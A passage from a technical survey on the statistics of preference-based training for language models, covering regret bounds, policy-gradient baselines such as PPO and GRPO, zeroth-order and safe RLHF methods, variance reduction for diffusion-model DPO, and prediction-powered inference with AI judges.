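rounds. For ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.1, the first expression is 10,000 and the second is a million, so the penalty can save up to 99% of the data. At τ = 0.0001 the first expression is ten million, the second applies, and the penalty no longer helps. The faster rate is available only when the target gap is smaller than τ.

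Without a penalty, the worst-case regret for dueling bandits is at least of order d√T when the number of candidates K is exponential in d. Di and colleagues match this lower bound up to logarithms and slope factors. With fewer candidates, older algorithms that ignore variance have a bound of order √(dT log K), which can be much smaller. For 100 features, four candidates per prompt and 10,000 rounds, that bound is about 1,200, while the variance-aware bound, d√(Σσ_t²), is 5,000 if the comparisons are near ties. The variance-aware bound would be smaller only if the average comparison were more lopsided than about 98.6 to 1.4.

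None of these lower bounds for dueling bandits contains the factor 1/κ that appears in the upper bounds. The same gap appears in Jia (2026), *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, presented at the AAAI conference, which compares two kinds of linear reward model. A sequence-level model gives the whole response one score. A token-level model has separate parameters for each of the H positions and adds up the scores. (Jia writes κ for the inverse slope, so 1/κ here is κ there.)

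| Reward model | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level | (1/κ) × d√T | d√T |
| Token-level | (1/κ) × dH^(3/2)√T | dH√T |

For responses of 100 tokens, the token-level lower bound is 100 times as high, and the upper bound is 1,000 times as high if κ is the same. The regret is higher because the learner has to estimate dH parameters from one label per pair of responses.

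But κ can differ. If each token can add or subtract up to 0.05, the totals for two 100-token responses can differ by up to 10. At that difference 1/κ is about 22,000, compared with about 4 for a sequence-level score with the same 0.05 limit. Jia avoids this by assuming a fixed range for reward differences, so each token in a long response can contribute very little. A token-level model that used the same parameters at every position would have only d parameters, like the sequence-level model, but its summed features could still produce large reward differences.

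## Reducing noise in the policy training step

Policy training adds its own noise, even with a finished reward model. The algorithm can't score every possible response to a prompt, so it samples a few, and a different sample would move the parameters in a different direction.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

For one prompt x, the expected reward is J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(x, y). Since the gradient of π_θ equals π_θ times the gradient of log π_θ,

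∇J = E[r(x, Y) u(Y)], with u(y) = ∇ log π_θ(y | x) and Y drawn from π_θ.

The vector u(y) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make response y more likely. With K sampled responses, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/K) Σ (rᵢ − b) uᵢ.

The number b is called the baseline, and setting b = 0 gives REINFORCE, the oldest version of the method. To include the KL penalty, the algorithm subtracts β log(π_θ/π_ref) from each reward; the rest of the formula stays the same.

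A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response has no effect on the mean of ĝ, because

E[b u(Y)] = b Σ_y π_θ(y | x) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) = b ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0.

This is a control variate: u has a known mean of zero, and b is its weight. The variance of one term, summed over all parameters, is

E[(r − b)²‖u‖²] − ‖∇J‖².

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best baseline,

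b* = E[r‖u‖²]/E[‖u‖²].

Using a baseline b instead of the optimal baseline b* adds (b − b*)² E[‖u‖²] to the variance, where u is the gradient of the response's log-probability. If ‖u‖² is uncorrelated with the reward, b* is the mean reward. Most algorithms use an estimate of the mean reward as the baseline, because calculating ‖u‖² would take a separate gradient for every response.

The mean reward can be a poor substitute for b*. Suppose the policy chooses between the two responses with rewards 1.2 and 0.4, gives the better one 90% of the time, and has one parameter, the log-odds of that response. Then u is 0.1 for the better response and −0.9 for the other, and b* is 0.48, far below the mean reward of 1.12. The variance is zero with b* as the baseline, 0.021 with no baseline, and 0.037 with the mean.

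But a Bradley–Terry reward model determines rewards only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If both rewards were 5 higher, the variance would be 2.70 without a baseline but still 0.037 with the mean as the baseline. A baseline's most reliable benefit is that it removes this constant.

### The baselines in use

Lambert covers PPO, leave-one-out and GRPO alongside REINFORCE as policy-gradient algorithms. They differ partly in their baselines, as does ReMax, a variant of REINFORCE. Suppose four sampled responses have rewards 3.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, a learned value function predicts 1.2, and the policy's most probable response has a reward of 2.0. The methods then multiply the four directions uᵢ by these weights:

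| Baseline | Weights | Unbiased? |
|---|---|---|
| None (REINFORCE) | 3.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | Yes |
| Learned value function (PPO) | 1.8, 0.3, −0.2, −0.7 | Only at λ = 1 |
| Reward of the greedy response (ReMax) | 1.0, −0.5, −1.0, −1.5 | Yes |
| Mean of the other samples (leave-one-out) | 2.0, 0, −0.67, −1.33 | Yes |
| Group mean | 1.5, 0, −0.5, −1.0 | Up to a constant factor |
| Group mean, divided by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.60, 0, −0.53, −1.07 | No |

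Without a baseline, the update tries to make all four responses more likely, including the worst. These pushes cancel only over many draws.

If the four rewards are equally likely under the policy and the length of u is unrelated to them, the variance is roughly proportional to the average squared weight. This average is 3.13 without a baseline, 0.97 with the value function, 1.13 with the greedy response and 1.17 with leave-one-out. The exact mean reward would give 0.88. Each baseline therefore removes more than 60% of the variance, a larger effect than switching from one baseline to another.

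**PPO** trains a second network, the value function, to predict the final reward from the tokens written so far. Let V_t be its prediction before token t, and δ_t = V_{t+1} − V_t the change that token t causes. For the last token, the actual reward takes the place of V_{t+1}. The weight on token t, called its advantage, is

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 1, the sum equals the final reward minus V_t. Because V_t depends only on earlier tokens, it is a valid baseline even if it is inaccurate. At λ = 0, the advantage is V_{t+1} − V_t. This is much less noisy because it ignores everything that happens later, but any error in the value function biases the gradient.

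Suppose a three-token response receives a reward of 3.0, and the value function's predictions before each token are 1.2, 2.0 and 2.6. The first token's advantage is 1.8 at λ = 1, 1.73 at λ = 0.95 and 0.8 at λ = 0. For long responses, even λ = 0.95 relies heavily on the value function. In a 100-token response, the last δ has a weight of only 0.6% in the first token's advantage. PPO also takes several steps on the same samples with clipped importance ratios, which is a separate source of bias.

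**ReMax** needs no second network, but it generates one more response per prompt, choosing the most probable token at every step. This greedy response doesn't depend on the sampled responses, so its reward is a valid baseline. The baseline works less well if the greedy response is much better or worse than the typical one.

**Leave-one-out** compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. The algorithm draws the responses independently, so the others carry no information about that response and the estimate is unbiased. Because this average is noisy, using it as the baseline instead of the exact mean raises the variance by a factor of about K/(K − 1), an increase of a third at K = 4 and 7% at K = 16.

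The full group mean includes response i, so it isn't independent of that response. Using it as the baseline only multiplies every leave-one-out weight by (K − 1)/K. At K = 4, the average gradient is therefore a quarter too small but has the right direction, and a higher learning rate corrects its size.

A larger group gives a better baseline but leaves fewer prompts in a batch of fixed size. Let S be the variance of one term with the exact mean as the baseline, and P the variance of the true gradient between prompts. The variance of a leave-one-out batch is then roughly proportional to

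K·P + S·K/(K − 1),

which is smallest at K = 1 + √(S/P). If sampling noise is nine times as large as the variation between prompts, the best group size is 4.

### Why dividing by the standard deviation adds bias

GRPO divides each weight by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Razin and colleagues showed that ordinary policy-gradient training is slow when the rewards barely differ. The division keeps updates at a steady size in that case. But the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt, so the division changes how much each prompt counts.

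Suppose long responses get 0.8 more reward than short ones on 20% of prompts and 0.08 less on the other 80%. One parameter, shared across all prompts, sets the probability of a long response, which is currently 50%. Long responses get 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.096 more reward on average, so following the true gradient would make them more likely. With large groups, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.4 on the first kind of prompt and 0.04 on the second. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps 2, so the average difference becomes 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.2 and the policy learns to write short responses. More samples don't correct this, because the normalised update no longer maximises the average reward.

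Dividing by the standard deviation also affects the weights within a single prompt, because an unusually high reward raises the standard deviation. With four samples, no weight can exceed √3 ≈ 1.73. Three rewards of 0 and one of 100 produce the same weights as three rewards of 0 and one of 1.

The risk is greatest when responses are nearly tied. If two responses are equally good but the reward model scores them 0.05 apart purely because of estimation error, GRPO trains on that difference as strongly as on a real one. The KL penalty limits the damage, but GRPO's normalisation makes the policy more sensitive to noise in the reward estimate.

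### The reward model's error doesn't average out

All K responses get their scores from the same reward model. Write r̂ for its rewards and r* for the true ones. With an unbiased baseline, the mean squared error of the gradient is

E‖ĝ − ∇J*‖² = (sampling variance)/K + E‖E[(r̂ − r*)u]‖²,

where J* is the expected true reward. The inner expectation in the last term is over responses, and the outer one is over repetitions of the label collection. More samples shrink only the sampling variance. The last term is the policy gradient of the reward model's error, and it is the same for every sample.

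Suppose people prefer the better of two responses 75% of the time, which means a reward gap of 1.10. The developer estimates this gap from 100 labels, with a standard error of 0.23. The policy gives the better response 80% of the time, and the baseline is the policy's mean estimated reward. The true gradient with respect to the log-odds of the better response is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.10 = 0.176.

| Samples K | Sampling error (× 10⁻³) | Reward-model error (× 10⁻³) | Total (× 10⁻³) |
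|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.1 | 1.4 | 19.5 |
| 16 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| 64 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 256 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The two parts are equal at 53 samples. Beyond that, adding labels helps more than adding samples. Using 400 labels instead of 100 would cut the reward-model part to about 0.3. If the reward model also overrated the better response by 0.3 in every repetition, this would add another 2.3, which neither more samples nor more labels of the same kind would remove.

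Fifty-three samples is a lot for one prompt but few for a whole training run, because the algorithm draws new responses at every step. Sampling errors largely cancel over thousands of steps, while the reward model's error pushes the policy in the same direction each time. A good baseline therefore lets training run faster or with smaller batches, but the policy still ends up near the one that is best for the estimated rewards.

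### Policy gradients directly from comparisons

In *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang and Ying (2024) avoid the reward model's error by estimating the policy gradient from people's comparisons during training, without a reward model. Their method also suits tasks where DPO's formula doesn't hold because the same actions can have different results, such as steering a robot in the wind.

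Each update has five steps:

1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 in the d-dimensional space of the policy's parameters, and form a second policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small distance.
2. Sample N pairs of responses, one from each policy.
3. Ask M people to compare each pair, and let p̂ be the share who prefer the second policy's response.
4. Convert each p̂ into a reward difference with the inverse sigmoid, log[p̂/(1 − p̂)], and average over the N pairs. Call the result D.
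5. Move the parameters along ĝ = (d/μ)Dv.

The estimator is called zeroth-order because it uses values of the objective but no derivatives. For small μ, the true value difference is about μ∇Jᵀv, so ĝ is about d·v(vᵀ∇J). The average of vvᵀ over random directions is the identity matrix divided by d, so ĝ averages to ∇J.

A gradient estimate from a single random direction is very noisy. Even if D were exact, the average squared length of ĝ would be d times that of the true gradient. With 100 parameters, the estimate is typically 10 times too long, and almost all of it points in irrelevant directions. With a billion parameters, it would be about 30,000 times too long.

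Human noise comes on top of this. If people prefer a response 75% of the time, the variance of the estimated reward difference is about 5.3/M for one pair. More pairs reduce this noise too, but repeated labels have a second purpose here, because the inverse sigmoid is curved and turns noise in p̂ into bias. For large M,

bias ≈ (2P − 1)/(2M·P(1 − P)),

where P is the true preference probability. Averaging over more pairs doesn't remove it.

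If everybody agrees, p̂ is 0 or 1 and the inverse sigmoid is infinite, so Zhang and Ying first trim p̂ to the range that the possible rewards allow. With P = 0.75 and rewards that can differ by at most 3, the true difference is 1.10 and the estimates behave as follows:

| Annotators per pair | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 1.20 | 0.65 |
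| 64 | 1.12 | 0.30 |

Averaging the raw votes would avoid this bias and need only one annotator per pair. But it would estimate the change in win rate, as DRPO does, rather than the change in reward.

Zhang and Ying prove that after T updates the average squared length of the gradient is of order

Hd/T + d²√(log M/M) + Hd^(3/2)/√N,

where H is the number of steps in a task and also the upper limit on its total reward. The terms come from the finite number of updates, the inversion bias and the limited number of pairs. The factor d/μ magnifies the inversion bias, so μ can't be as small as in ordinary zeroth-order optimisation. The theorem sets μ² to about the larger of 1/√M and H/√(dN).

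Bringing the squared gradient below ε takes on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ human judgments, up to a logarithmic factor. Halving ε therefore takes about 32 times as many judgments, and with d = 100 the factor d⁸ alone is 10¹⁶. A small gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy, since the policy may only have reached a local optimum.

The bound probably overstates the error for a given M, because it allows for an inversion bias of order 1/√M, while the sigmoid's bias is of order 1/M. The bias also has the same sign as the reward difference, so much of it cancels between pairs when the two policies are similar and each wins about half the time.

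Zhang and Ying tested the method with simulated annotators on a five-by-five grid, where an agent takes 20 steps, each going the wrong way with probability 0.4. Every update used 1,000 pairs, each judged by 1,000 annotators. The final policy scored 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a reward model with PPO, 1.71 for a version of DPO that collects new comparisons as it trains, and −4.13 for ordinary DPO, each with a margin of ±0.09. The lead over PPO is only slightly larger than the combined margins.

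With a different preference model, reducing the panel to 100 annotators barely changed the result, from 2.13 to 2.02, but made training less stable. Zhang and Ying also split the parameters into blocks that separate workers updated in parallel, each with its own small panel of annotators. With more blocks, training converged faster but to a worse policy, as expected if smaller panels have a larger inversion bias.

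### Adding a safety constraint

A constrained version followed in April 2026. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximise helpfulness, V_r, on the condition that harmlessness, V_g, is at least b. They combine the two as

V_r + λ(V_g − b),

and adjust the weight λ during training. It rises while the policy violates the condition and falls while the policy satisfies it with room to spare.

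For this adjustment, annotators also judge single responses as harmless or not, because comparisons only show which of two responses is less harmful, and both could violate the limit. The algorithm inverts the share of "harmless" judgments to estimate V_g − b.

Liu and colleagues analyse two algorithms. One estimates the advantage of every action in every situation, which takes comparisons for each combination. The other perturbs the whole policy at random, as Zhang and Ying do, and can work with fewer comparisons per update. The bounds on the average gap in V_r to the best policy that meets the condition are of order

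- √(1/T) + √(log M/M) + γ^H/(1 − γ) for separate advantages;
- d/T^(1/4) + d^(3/2)√(log M/M) + d^(3/2)√(γ^H/(1 − γ)) for random perturbations.

Here γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step into the future, and H is the length at which the algorithm cuts off an interaction. For random perturbations, the bound on violations of the safety condition has (log M/M)^(1/4) instead of the square root, so halving that term takes about 16 times as many annotators, rather than four times as many.

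These guarantees bound the distance to the best policy, which is stronger than guaranteeing a small gradient. They assume the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every situation, which is impossible for a language model.

The simulations used 10 situations, four actions and panels of 16, 64 or 256 annotators. With separate advantages, increasing the panel from 16 to 64 annotators gave most of the improvement in reward, and increasing it to 256 added almost nothing. Random perturbations converged much more slowly, and with 16 annotators they settled at a markedly worse policy. This fits the theory, because the perturbation method multiplies any inversion bias by d/μ.

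### Diffusion language models and the LLaDA 1.5 method

DPO needs the log-probability of each response. An ordinary language model can calculate this exactly, one token at a time. A masked diffusion model starts from a response in which every token is hidden and fills in the tokens over several steps, in no fixed order, so a developer has to estimate the log-probability by random sampling. This adds noise that DPO doesn't have with an ordinary language model.

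*LLaDA 1.5* proposes a method called VRPO to reduce this noise. Ye and colleagues use the same name for a different method. The *LLaDA 1.5* version has no auxiliary preference model and doesn't reduce noise from the human comparisons.

It replaces log π(y | x) with a lower bound, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). To estimate the bound, the developer hides a random share t of the response's tokens, adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens, and divides by t. Averaging over many values of t and many choices of hidden tokens gives an unbiased estimate B̂ of the bound. The implied reward difference in the DPO loss is then

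ŝ = β[B̂_θ(Yw) − B̂_ref(Yw)] − β[B̂_θ(Yl) − B̂_ref(Yl)],

and the loss is −log σ(ŝ).

Noise in ŝ makes the loss noisy and, because the loss is curved, biased. If the true difference is 0 and ŝ is +1 or −1 equally often, the loss is 0.31 or 1.31, which averages 0.81, while the loss at the true difference is 0.69. The gradient is also biased, so training pushes too hard on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. If the true difference is 2, DPO should push the pair apart with weight 0.12, but if ŝ is 1 or 3 equally often, the average weight is 0.16.

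*LLaDA 1.5* proves that the bias of the loss is at most the average standard deviation of ŝ, and that the added variance is at most four times the average variance of ŝ, divided by the batch size. A larger batch therefore reduces the variance but not the bias. When Var(ŝ) is small, the curvature of the loss gives a tighter limit on the bias, Var(ŝ)/8.

The method has three parts:

- **More samples.** It uses n = 8 partly hidden copies of each response instead of one, which takes about eight times the computation.
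- **A different t for each sample.** With n_t values of t and n_y choices of hidden tokens for each, the variance of B̂ is V_t/n_t + V_y/(n_t·n_y), where V_t is the variance between values of t and V_y the variance within them. For a fixed n = n_t·n_y, this is smallest with n values of t and one choice each.
- **Shared random numbers.** The policy and the reference policy fill in the same hidden tokens. Their errors are then similar and mostly cancel in B̂_θ − B̂_ref.

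*LLaDA 1.5* calls sharing random draws between estimates "antithetic sampling", but the usual name is common random numbers. Antithetic sampling usually means pairing draws whose errors have opposite signs.

The ablations measure each part separately:

| Values of t × choices for each | Shared numbers | Variance of ŝ | Variance of gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
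| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, IFEval tests how well a model follows exact instructions, and Arena-Hard tests general helpfulness. The gradient column covers only one layer of the network.

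Most of the measured variances fit the formula. Fitting it to the rows for 1 × 4 and 4 × 1 gives V_t ≈ 6.8 and V_y ≈ 2.0 on the scale of ŝ, which predicts 3.9 for 2 × 2 and 1.1 for 8 × 1. But for a single sample the formula predicts 8.8, a fifth of the measured 44.0. A few extreme values may explain the difference, since the measurements used only 128 pairs. Alternatively, the model trained on single samples may have moved further from the reference policy.

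Sharing random numbers cuts the variance of ŝ by a factor of about 1,000, which would require a correlation of about 0.999 between the two models' errors. Yet without sharing, the GSM8K score is only 0.8 points lower and the Arena-Hard score is higher than in any other row. One reason is that the reference policy doesn't change during training, so its noise affects only the weight on each pair and not the direction of the update. That weight always lies between 0 and 1, and when ŝ has a standard deviation of 47, it is close to 0 or 1 almost at random and averages about a half. Training still makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, but the updates no longer shrink once the model has learned a pair.

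The finished model, trained with the 8 × 1 setting on 350,000 preference pairs, improved on its starting model by 4.7 points on GSM8K, 3.0 on HumanEval, 4.0 on IFEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. It lost 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The starting model had no preference training, so these gains include the effect of the data, some of which came from stronger models. On GSM8K, training with a single sample gave 1.5 of the 4.7 points, and the lower variance at n = 8 gave the other 3.2. Differences on HumanEval are less reliable because it has only 164 problems and each score has a standard error of about 4 points.

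In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) extend the method to single responses that people have marked as good or bad. They spread the samples over different values of t, share random numbers between the two models, and subtract the batch average of B̂_θ − B̂_ref from each response's value. They prove that this average leaves less sampling variance than any other common baseline with the same mean. But because the baseline is inside a sigmoid, it also changes what the model learns, unlike a baseline in the policy gradient. An automated judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on another. As with LLaDA 1.5, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of lower variance from the effect of the preference data.

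## When lower variance brings bias

A method that lowers the variance of an estimate can still raise its error if it also shifts the estimate's average. Suppose it cuts the variance by v/n, where n is the number of comparisons, and adds a bias b. The mean squared error then changes by b² − v/n, so the method helps only while

n < v/b².

As labels accumulate, a biased method saves less variance but its bias stays the same, so more data favours the less biased method. In the two-response example, clipping DRPO's importance ratios helped only with fewer than about 25 comparisons.

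### VRPO with the wrong reference policy

VRPO generates its unlabelled pairs from the reference policy. In the example with a length-only reward model, people choose the longer response 90% of the time in kind A and 60% in kind B. The reference policy produces both kinds equally often, so the model should fit 75%. If the developer instead generates the new pairs from a slightly different policy, which produces kind A a fraction s of the time, and the auxiliary model is accurate, VRPO's estimate averages 0.9s + 0.6(1 − s), a bias of 0.3(s − 0.5). The variance saved is still 0.0225/n.

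| Share of kind A in the generated pairs | Average estimate | Bias | Comparisons at which the advantage ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (correct) | 0.750 | 0 | never |
| 0.51 | 0.753 | 0.003 | 2,500 |
| 0.55 | 0.765 | 0.015 | 100 |
| 0.70 | 0.810 | 0.060 | 6 |

The difference between 90% and 60% cancels out of the last column, which equals 0.25/(s − 0.5)². VRPO replaces the share of kind A among the labelled pairs with the share among the generated pairs. With 2,500 labelled pairs, the observed share has a standard error of one percentage point, so replacing it with a generated share that is one point off does not reduce the error.

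For the same reason, the bias is hard to detect from the labels until it has cancelled the benefit. At break-even, the corrected and uncorrected estimates differ on average by only one standard error of their difference. Confidence intervals become unreliable later. A nominal 95% interval around VRPO's estimate still contains the true value about 93% of the time at 2,500 comparisons, but only about 35% of the time at 100,000.

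A weaker correction is safer. Applying a third of the correction keeps five ninths of the variance reduction but adds only a ninth of the squared bias, so with s = 0.51 the advantage lasts until 12,500 comparisons. A better auxiliary model does not prevent the bias. If the model gives the two kinds probabilities q_A and q_B, the bias is (s − 0.5)(q_A − q_B), which is zero only when q_A = q_B, and in that case the correction does not reduce variance.

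This bias disappears if the reward model is correct. At VRPO's estimate, the average gradient of the loss is zero. With an accurate auxiliary model, the labelled pairs contribute only label noise to that average, and the noise cancels in the long run. In the earlier notation, what remains is

E_new[(p − P)v] = 0,

where the average is over the generated pairs. A correct reward model has p = P on every pair at the true parameters, so those parameters solve the equation whichever policy generated the pairs. The fit of a misspecified model, as before, depends on the mix of pairs.

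The theorems of Ye and colleagues therefore guarantee double robustness only if the reward model is correct, and variance reduction only if it is misspecified.

| Supporting models | Reward model correct | Reward model misspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | No bias, no saving | No bias, lower variance |
| Only the reference policy right | No bias, no saving | No bias, saving depends on the auxiliary model |
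| Only the auxiliary model right | No bias, no saving | Bias, lower variance |
| Both wrong | Bias | Bias |

In the IMDb experiment, where the best possible expected reward was 1, VRPO reached about 0.95 at most temperatures when both supporting models were correct. It reached 0.8 to 0.95 when only one was correct and less than 0.8 when neither was. Ye and colleagues note that their reward model was probably misspecified, so the double robustness theorem didn't strictly apply. A small misspecification would explain the pattern, because it produces only a small bias.

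For the TL;DR experiment, the VRPO paper used a public model as the reference policy. That model had been trained on a filtered version of the dataset and hadn't generated the labelled responses. VRPO still beat DPO, but by less than on the Helpful and Harmless data, and the paper attributes the smaller margin mainly to the wrong reference policy. The comparison can't isolate that cause, because the two datasets differ in other ways and DPO's loss also contains the reference policy.

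### Pooling or correcting an AI judge's labels

The AI judge in the earlier win-rate example put the new policy's win rate at 70% when the true rate was 60%. Mixing its labels with human ones biases the pooled estimate too. With nine judge labels for every human label, the pooled win rate averages 69%, however large the dataset.

A developer who knew the size of the bias could give the judge less weight. Let σ² be the variance of one human label, and suppose the judge has scored so many pairs that its average has no noise. With weight ω on the judge, the MSE is (1 − ω)²σ²/n + ω²b². At the best ω this equals

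σ²/(n + σ²/b²),

which is the variance of n + σ²/b² human labels. With σ² = 0.24 and b = 0.1, the judge is worth 24 human labels, even if it scores a million pairs. A judge that was off by only two percentage points would be worth 600.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) removes the judge's bias instead of diluting it, by using the judge as a control variate. Suppose people label n pairs, and the judge scores those pairs and N others from the same source. At the best weight λ, the earlier control-variate formula gives a variance of σ²[(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(N + n)], where ρ is the correlation between the judge's score and the human label. This simplifies to

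(σ²/n)(1 − ρ²N/(N + n)).

For 1,000 human labels, the formula implies the following precision:

| Extra pairs scored by the judge | ρ = 0.35 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,065 labels | 1,143 labels | 1,220 labels |
| 10,000 | 1,125 labels | 1,294 labels | 1,486 labels |
| Very many | 1,140 labels | 1,333 labels | about 1,560 labels |

PPI's gain grows in proportion to the number of human labels, unlike the pooled estimate's. With ρ = 0.6 and the 10-point bias, PPI beats even the ideally weighted pool once there are more than 43 human labels.

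Real judges have so far had a ρ below 0.6. The savings that Zhou and colleagues measured in 2025 on Chatbot Arena votes correspond to a ρ of about 0.35 for GPT-4 and 0.50 for the fine-tuned Skywork model. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* reports a 36% lower MSE with a panel of ten judges, which would require a ρ of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. But its "human" preferences came from a reward model that always gives the same answer for a given pair, so they contain none of the label noise that limits ρ with real annotators.

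PPI also becomes biased if the unlabelled pairs come from a different source than the labelled ones. In the earlier control-variate example, the best λ was 2/3, and the correction cut the variance per label from 0.24 to 0.20. If the judge's average were 0.03 higher on the unlabelled pairs because a newer model had written them, the estimate would be off by 2/3 × 0.03 = 0.02. With more than 0.04/0.02² = 100 labels, the squared bias would exceed the reduction in variance, and the plain average of the labels would have a lower mean squared error.

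### When earlier votes decide the next comparison

Public leaderboards often deliberately break the same-source condition by using earlier votes to choose which models to compare. If the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately true, this biases the fitted scores, just as selecting pairs biased the length-only reward model.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends PPI to this case with a method called PP-Rank. PP-Rank removes the bias by dividing each human comparison's contribution by the probability with which the platform chose that pair of models. In the paper's main simulation, the platform ranks ten models. It picks one of the 45 possible pairs at random 10% of the time, and otherwise picks a pair from the current top five. A pair with at least one model outside the top five has a 1 in 450 chance of being picked in each round, so it appears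 about 22 times in 10,000 rounds, and each appearance is given a weight of 450.

The judge helps most on such pairs, because the large weight multiplies only the difference between the human label and λ times the judge's prediction. PP-Rank can use a separate λ for each pair of models, but this simulation used the same λ for all pairs.

| Method | Lowest coverage of nominal 90% intervals |
|---|---|
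| Judge only | 0% |
| PPI++, without probability weights | 0% |
| Human labels, without probability weights | 40% |
| Human labels, weighted | 88% |
| PP-Rank | 88% |

These figures are for the least well covered of the 45 score differences. PPI++ fails completely because it uses the judge to narrow intervals centred on the wrong value. PP-Rank reduced the MSE of the scores from 0.0112 to 0.0072 and narrowed the intervals by 19%, compared with using weighted human labels alone.

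A good judge also lets the platform explore less. In a second simulation, where comparisons had different prices, PP-Rank cut the cost by 53% at about the same precision when the judge's predictions matched the true preference probabilities exactly. The saving was 14% when the predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with those probabilities, and almost nothing when they were unrelated. But the platform still has to explore, because if the chance of choosing a pair falls to zero while people still disagree about it, no regular estimator of that pair's win rate can have an error that shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate, even if it uses the judge's predictions.

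### Doing without the sigmoid

The Bradley–Terry model lowers variance at the risk of bias because it assumes that the link function, which turns a reward difference into a preference probability, is a sigmoid. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) treats the link as unknown.

Under one of the link functions in his simulations, people choose the better response 56% of the time if the reward difference is 1 and 94% of the time if it is 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these percentages correspond to differences of 0.24 and 2.76, so the larger difference appears to be more than eleven times the smaller one when it is only twice as large. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, then A is better than C by 2, and no Bradley–Terry rewards reproduce all three preference rates.

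Kallus looks for the policy with the highest reward within a fixed budget of KL divergence from the reference policy. Doubling every reward leaves this policy unchanged, so the scale of the rewards doesn't matter. As in DPO, each candidate policy implies a reward difference t for every comparison, up to that scale. The preference probability is then Ψ(t), where Ψ is some unknown increasing function. Kallus proposes three methods:

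- PSPO finds the increasing curve that best fits the labels for each candidate policy, and chooses the policy with the best fit.
- OSPO estimates the curve by smoothing the labels against t. Its objective is built so that errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy.
- RSPO doesn't estimate the curve. It looks for a policy whose t is higher on comparisons that the first response won than on those it lost.

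If the policy class is simple enough, the error bounds for OSPO and RSPO shrink as √(log n/n). This is nearly the rate for a known link, so not knowing the link mainly makes the constant larger. For richer classes, the bounds can shrink more slowly. In one of Kallus's examples, OSPO's bound falls as n^(−1/4) and RSPO's as n^(−1/12), up to logarithms. Halving the bound then takes 16 times as much data with OSPO and 4,096 times as much with RSPO. Kallus proves that PSPO converges but gives no rate.

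The minimum precision lost by not knowing the link depends on the features. The overall trend of the labels along t is used to estimate the link, so only differences in features between comparisons with the same t help to choose the policy. If the average of every feature at a given t is linear in t, as it is for normally distributed features, then in a large sample only the scale of the reward is lost, and the KL budget makes that scale unnecessary. RSPO can lose more than this minimum. Kallus notes that, for linear models, the ranking estimator behind RSPO generally has a larger variance than the best possible estimator.

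The break-even rule now applies in reverse, so a method that removes a bias b but adds variance c/n is worth using once n exceeds c/b². In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well when the sigmoid was correct, but DPO got worse as the true link moved away from it. OSPO did best throughout, so the extra variance hardly mattered in that setting. PSPO's results were lower but almost unaffected by the link. The practical version of RSPO, which uses a logistic loss, lost some robustness.

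Kallus also trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on simulated preferences for 5,000 prompts. DPO again did worse under the wrong link, but OSPO and PSPO were noisier than in the first experiment, and RSPO was the most stable of his three methods. Because the experiment had only four repetitions, he recommends reading these results qualitatively.

All three methods still assume that the preference probability depends only on the reward difference and that the policy class contains the best policy. They correct a wrong curve but not cyclic preferences or a reward that the model can't represent.

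### The KL penalty as a deliberate bias

When the reward model is exact, the KL penalty only lowers reward, as in the earlier 75–25 example. But if the reward model is noisy, keeping the policy close to the reference policy can prevent larger losses of reward.

Suppose people prefer the better of two responses 75% of the time, a reward gap of 1.10, and the reference policy already gives the better one 90% of the time. With a penalty weight of τ = 1 and the exact reward, the odds of the better response rise from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1. The policy still gives the worse response once in 28 times, which costs 0.039 on average. Without a penalty, it always gives the response with the higher estimated reward. If the estimated gap has normally distributed noise, the average losses are:

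| Standard error of the estimated gap | No penalty | τ = 1 | Reference policy, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.110 |
| 0.6 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.110 |
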